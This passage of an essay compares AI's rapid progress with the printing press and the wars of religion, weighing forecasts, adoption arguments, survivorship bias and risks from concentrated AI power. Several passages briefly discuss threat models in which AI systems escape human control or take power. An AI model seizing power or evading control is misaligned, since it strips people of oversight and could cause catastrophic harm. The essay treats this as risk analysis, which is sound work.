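The tenfold figure describes the length of tasks on a test, so the effect on society may not grow tenfold. METR wrote in 2025 that the connection with real-world impact was unclear. The trend itself looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift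 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The same proportional increase in AI's time horizon is not always equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's leading models are well past 30 minutes.

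A more serious doubt is whether the test trend holds in real use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with internal records from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models manage at work, and 41 times as long for Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. A few months of data from one company cannot settle the matter, but they are a good reason not to treat the test trend as a forecast for workplaces.

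### Fast technology, slow institutions

If the technology keeps improving at this rate, institutions may not have time to adapt. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. On the current trend, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

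The sixteenth-century Church was also slow to respond. The Council of Trent first met 28 years after the Ninety-Five Theses and did not finish until 1563. But the printing press was essentially the same in 1563 as in 1517, whereas officials who regulate AI may finish their rules for one kind of system after most people have moved on to another.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its adoption, which depends on people and organizations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be similarly slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives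 their view some support, describing the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large."

The history of printing also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The press hardly changed in the 67 years before Luther, so those years were mostly a period of adoption. Comparing 67 years with 3.6 months therefore compares the adoption of printing with the improvement of AI. The contrast in adoption times is smaller but still large, since AI passed a billion users within about four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of those users have not reorganized their work around AI, which is the part of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

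Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where the people who build the tools are also the first to use them. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI. AI research could therefore speed up for some time while hospitals and courts change very little. Slow adoption would then protect people from today's systems but would not stop AI companies from building much stronger ones.

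### Two forecasts, different milestones

Forecasts for advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The paper also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of past predictions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected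 it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The different milestones explain part of the gap. AI research is one occupation, and much of it is done in code that a computer can test, so AI could master it long before it masters every other desk job. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone covers nearly everything and sets the bar at top experts, so the forecasts do disagree about that one. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the METR assessment that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. Such a surprising result is a good reason to change a forecast, but it also makes the new forecast depend heavily on a single report with much of its evidence redacted.

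### How quickly hostile camps form

Even on the shortest forecasts, a repeat of the wars of religion would need two sides willing to fight. The history of the sixteenth century suggests that these can form in less than a generation. German peasants rose seven years after the Ninety-Five Theses, and by 1531 Protestant princes and cities had a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League. Calvin's Geneva began sending pastors to France in 1555, and civil war broke out there in 1562. The Hussites had revolted within four years of Jan Hus's death, without the printing press. Much of the process consisted of existing forces choosing a side.

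Radio, a newer medium, had its effect even faster in Rwanda. The station RTLM went on the air in July 1993, nine months before the genocide of the Tutsi began. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) attributes about a tenth of participation in the killing to its broadcasts. But the division between Hutu and Tutsi was much older than the station, and extremists had already organized militias.

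Raising people inside the rival camps did take generations. By 1618 Lutherans and Catholics had spent decades teaching children from different catechisms, and many of the soldiers had inherited a quarrel that their great-grandparents had chosen. That helps explain why the fighting could last so long, but wars had started well before 1618. A conflict in which AI plays a large part could also start without such preparation if it followed an existing division, such as the one between the United States and China, which both already have armies.

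## What the eventual peace can show about catastrophic risk

Some writers treat the peace and prosperity that followed the wars of religion as a reason to go ahead with AI. The economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known version of this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He acknowledges costs of the printing press, including the wars of religion, "the bloody 17th century," and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. But he thinks anyone redoing world history would take the press "in a heartbeat," because it made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible.

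Cowen adds that nobody had much idea what would follow when printing or fossil fuel use began, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism," which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks arguing about the future makes people gloomy, because destruction is much easier to describe than a new society that holds together. He supports AI safety work and has funded some of it, but concludes that "we should take the plunge."

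### Uncertainty and base rates

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Having no idea what to expect would not reassure anyone.

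Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have meant. One candidate is the base-rate argument that people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, so the risk from a new one is close to zero. He counters that about a dozen times a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which gives a risk of about 100 percent. Each argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Neither percentage means much without a reason to include AI in its reference class.

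Counting possible futures is also an unreliable way to estimate the chance of extinction. If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, this method gives it a 1 percent chance, but anyone can lower that figure by thinking up more harmless futures. Inventing more stories about friendly aliens does not make the starship safer. Alexander also rejects the rule that an unproven danger should be given zero probability. He recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done the study.

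Alexander's list of species is shaky. Paleoanthropologists disagree about several of the lines of descent, and a species that slowly evolves into another has not been exterminated. His argument still holds, because it requires only that the list of inventions not be the obvious choice. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose that list, since they class AI with electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is a separate species. They also argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection applies to Alexander's estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction. (Pinker's skeptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three.) It applies equally to anyone who uses the history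 of printing to argue that the chance is low.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also replied to Cowen and accepts most of what Cowen says about the past. He thinks printing and almost all other major inventions were good, but that they turned out well because people made all the decisions. If companies build systems that are smarter and faster than people and can copy themselves, Mowshowitz expects those systems to end up in charge, and he thinks most of the goals they might have would leave little that people value. He does not think this argument requires a detailed forecast, but it does require AI to act much more independently than today's systems do.

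### No option of standing still

Cowen's strongest point is that "ongoing stasis" is not an option. He writes that Americans have spent decades in a bubble, in which their country dominated abroad and technology did not change radically, and that this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. If they refuse AI, he argues, they will get the upheaval without the benefits, which he thinks include help against other threats to humanity's survival. He sees no prospect of an international agreement and no advantage in letting China go first.

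This is a good argument against trying to keep things as they are, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. Cowen himself raises the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Mowshowitz answers that if everyone has to fly eventually, people should spend the time until then making the plane safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposes to keep improving AI, but slowly enough for work on its risks to keep up. He lists losing control of AI systems among those risks.

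Cowen has held to his position. His March 2026 Free Press column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, warns that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government does. That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." He has become more definite about the economy, and his forecasts are modest for a technology he compared with the printing press. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to raising annual growth from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. In a talk covered by Fortune (2026), he predicted no mass unemployment, but psychological and institutional adjustment may be a harder problem.

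He has also challenged people who worry about AI to give investment advice based on their fears. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the advice he received from them was mostly bullish, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia worked out well. Investments are a poor test of extinction risk in any case, because no investor would survive to collect the returns.

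### What the peace was like

The gains that followed printing were large, but the Thirty Years' War, which came before them, was enormous. Cowen's judgment on printing is often extended into a stabilization story, in which a similar upheaval will also end in a lasting peace and large net gains. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, counts about 1.8 million dead soldiers and at least 3.2 million dead civilians in that war. The Empire lost at least a fifth of its population, proportionally far more than Europe lost in either world war. Wikipedia's *Thirty Years' War* gives a range of 4.5 to 8 million deaths, and Mark (2022), in *Thirty Years' War*, uses the top figure.

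Roberts, in *The Thirty Years' War*, cites estimates that the German population fell by as much as 40 percent, from around 20 million to 12 million. The historian Günther Franz, an influential source for such figures, compared populations before and after the war, so his losses include people who moved away and children who were never born, as well as people who died. Wilson told History Revealed that the Empire took about 60 years after the war to regain its earlier population. By then, almost everyone who had lived through the war was dead, so most of the benefits of the peace went to people who had not suffered in the war.

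Two of the best-known settlements, the Peace of Augsburg and the Edict of Nantes, failed. The Peace of Augsburg let subjects who disagreed with their prince's choice of church move away, but it left out the Calvinists, and Protestantism kept spreading beyond the agreed boundaries. In France, the Huguenots lost their fortified towns in the 1620s, and in the 1680s the king's soldiers lodged in Protestant homes until the families converted. When Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685, he banned Protestant worship and forbade ordinary Huguenots to leave France, though perhaps 200,000 left anyway.

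In Bohemia, peace meant that one side had won. Emperor Ferdinand II crushed the Protestant revolt in 1620, expelled the Protestant clergy, and in 1627 ordered Protestant nobles to convert or emigrate. By a common estimate, 150,000 people went into exile. The Peace of Westphalia did little for Bohemia's Protestants. In most of the Empire, it fixed each territory's public worship as it had stood in 1624, which protected people even if their ruler later changed his church, but the emperor exempted most of his own lands. Protestants in Bohemia gained the legal right to worship only in 1781. Rulers elsewhere also kept enforcing conformity, and in 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants out of his lands.

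Westphalia was still a better treaty than Augsburg. It let Catholics and Protestants in the Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly, deal with religious questions in separate groups, so that neither could outvote the other. The Empire never had another general war of religion. Political scientists have often explained this by saying the treaties created sovereign states that agreed to stay out of one another's affairs. Andreas Osiander disputes that account in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001). He points out that the treaties contain no such principle, and that the German princes still belonged to an Empire whose laws and courts protected the weaker ones. If Osiander is right, the peace is a precedent for rivals living under shared rules, and it gives no reason to expect that rivals without such rules will make peace.

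### Learning from survivors

Everyone who now weighs printing against the wars lives in a world that came through both. Survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that came through it, therefore affects the choice of precedent. Ocean-going ships also changed the world within a century of Gutenberg. Europeans usually remember them as progress, but they brought conquest, forced labor and disease to the Taíno of the Caribbean, most of whom had died within about fifty years of Columbus's landing in 1492. A list of precedents for AI that included the Taíno's experience would be much less reassuring.

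Extinction raises a separate problem because nobody would be left to observe it. Suppose an upheaval has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and both figures seem equally likely beforehand. Only survivors can write reports afterwards, so every report would be that humanity survived, whichever figure is correct. But a report is about twice as likely to exist if the risk was 1 percent, because the chance of survival was then 99 percent rather than 50 percent.

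| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone survives to report | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that a report, if there is one, says "we came through" | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of this figure afterwards, if survival does not count as evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of this figure afterwards, if survival counts as evidence | 66% | 34% |

Even if survival counts, one success proves little. The expected risk of a second, identical upheaval falls from 25.5 percent to about 17 percent.

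Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this kind occur. In their example, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives in 50 of the other 500. People therefore remain in 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković had called this ratio the "anthropic overconfidence parameter" in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

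In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He explains that the calculation starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will find, whereas real survivors know what they have found and want to work out the risk. Suppose there are 10,000 worlds where the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, and 10,000 where it is one in eleven. After eleven periods, about 386 low-risk worlds will have survived with exactly one eruption on record, compared with only about 5 high-risk ones. People who find one eruption in eleven periods can therefore be fairly sure that the true rate is low, as their record suggests.

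Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, the Martian could have discovered it, but people on Earth could not. Thomas argues that both should still draw the same conclusion from the record they share. He expects some philosophers to disagree, because the argument depends on a contested view of what people should believe before they know who they are.

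Thomas's reply does not make the Reformation a good precedent. He gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, although it would be good evidence if he had picked the ten at random when they were young. Writers who choose printing because it is famous for ending well are likewise selecting a case by its outcome. Printing also never threatened to kill everyone. Even if the Thirty Years' War had been twice as deadly, plenty of people would have survived to write its history, so the choice of case matters far more here than the puzzle about extinction.

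Humanity's whole past is a fairer sample, but it covers different dangers. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate of extinction risk from natural causes such as asteroids. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall found that humanity would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the annual risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. Advanced AI has existed for only a few of those years.

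### How the comparison can understate the risk

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that humanity had been through similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through." Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes him and agrees that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems that technology creates. But Nielsen thinks that AI far beyond human ability would make this record a weaker guide. Such AI could speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin," cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, for example by starting a deadly pandemic. The pamphlets of the 1520s did not give their readers the means to kill millions of people. Nielsen also thinks that such AI could take power itself, but that the amount of power matters more than who holds it, since an obedient system could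 do terrible harm for a doomsday cult.

Germany's recovery also depended on places that the war had not ruined. Swiss settlers moved into emptied villages in the southwest, and Bohemian exiles found refuge in Saxony and Poland. An engineered pandemic or an AI takeover could reach every region, leaving nowhere to flee and nobody outside to help. Either could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Europe's recovery from a regional war is very weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

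The wars ended because leaders on each side could agree to stop and then make their armies obey. Even then, Swedish troops stayed in Germany until they received most of the five million thalers the Empire had promised them. If people lose control of AI systems, there may be no one on the other side who would accept money or could sign a treaty.

### How it can overstate the risk

The comparison can also make AI look too dangerous. The wars of religion had causes besides printing, and a forecast of a century of war has little support unless those causes have modern equivalents.

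Most people who died in the Thirty Years' War died of disease or hunger, because armies took food from the land they crossed and carried infections with them. Governments at the time could do little for a region that had lost its harvest. Rich countries now have antibiotics, food reserves and unemployment insurance. These make people who lose their livelihoods less likely to turn to violence, and make violence less likely to kill on the same scale. Palmer's hopes for a managed transition depend on institutions like these. Governments and companies also test AI systems for dangerous abilities, though imperfectly, and Gutenberg's contemporaries had nothing comparable. But several states now have nuclear weapons, and a war between them could kill more people in a day than died in the entire Thirty Years' War.

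### Scattered presses, concentrated models

The comparison may also direct attention to the wrong kind of risk. Early printers worked under many rulers, and no printer could control what the others produced. The main political danger was that rival groups could organize and nobody could stop them. The strongest AI models, however, belong to a few firms. This concentration makes it easier for one company or government to use them to seize power, and a single flaw could affect everyone who relies on the same model. It also makes a slowdown like Amodei's more practical, because there are few companies to persuade or supervise.

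The balance could change if freely available models catch up. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Cowen and the economist Daron Acemoglu discuss whether open-source models make centralization less of a worry. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz compares a world with one dominant AI power to a world with many and sees dangers in both. Spreading the models makes it harder for anyone to seize control but gives more people the chance to misuse them.

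If power over AI stays concentrated, Bohemia after 1620 is a closer precedent than Germany after 1648. The Habsburgs won outright in Bohemia, and Protestants there waited a century and a half for toleration, until a later Habsburg ruler chose to grant it. Many of them could leave for a country where the emperor had no power, but if one government controlled the strongest AI worldwide, its opponents would have nowhere to go.
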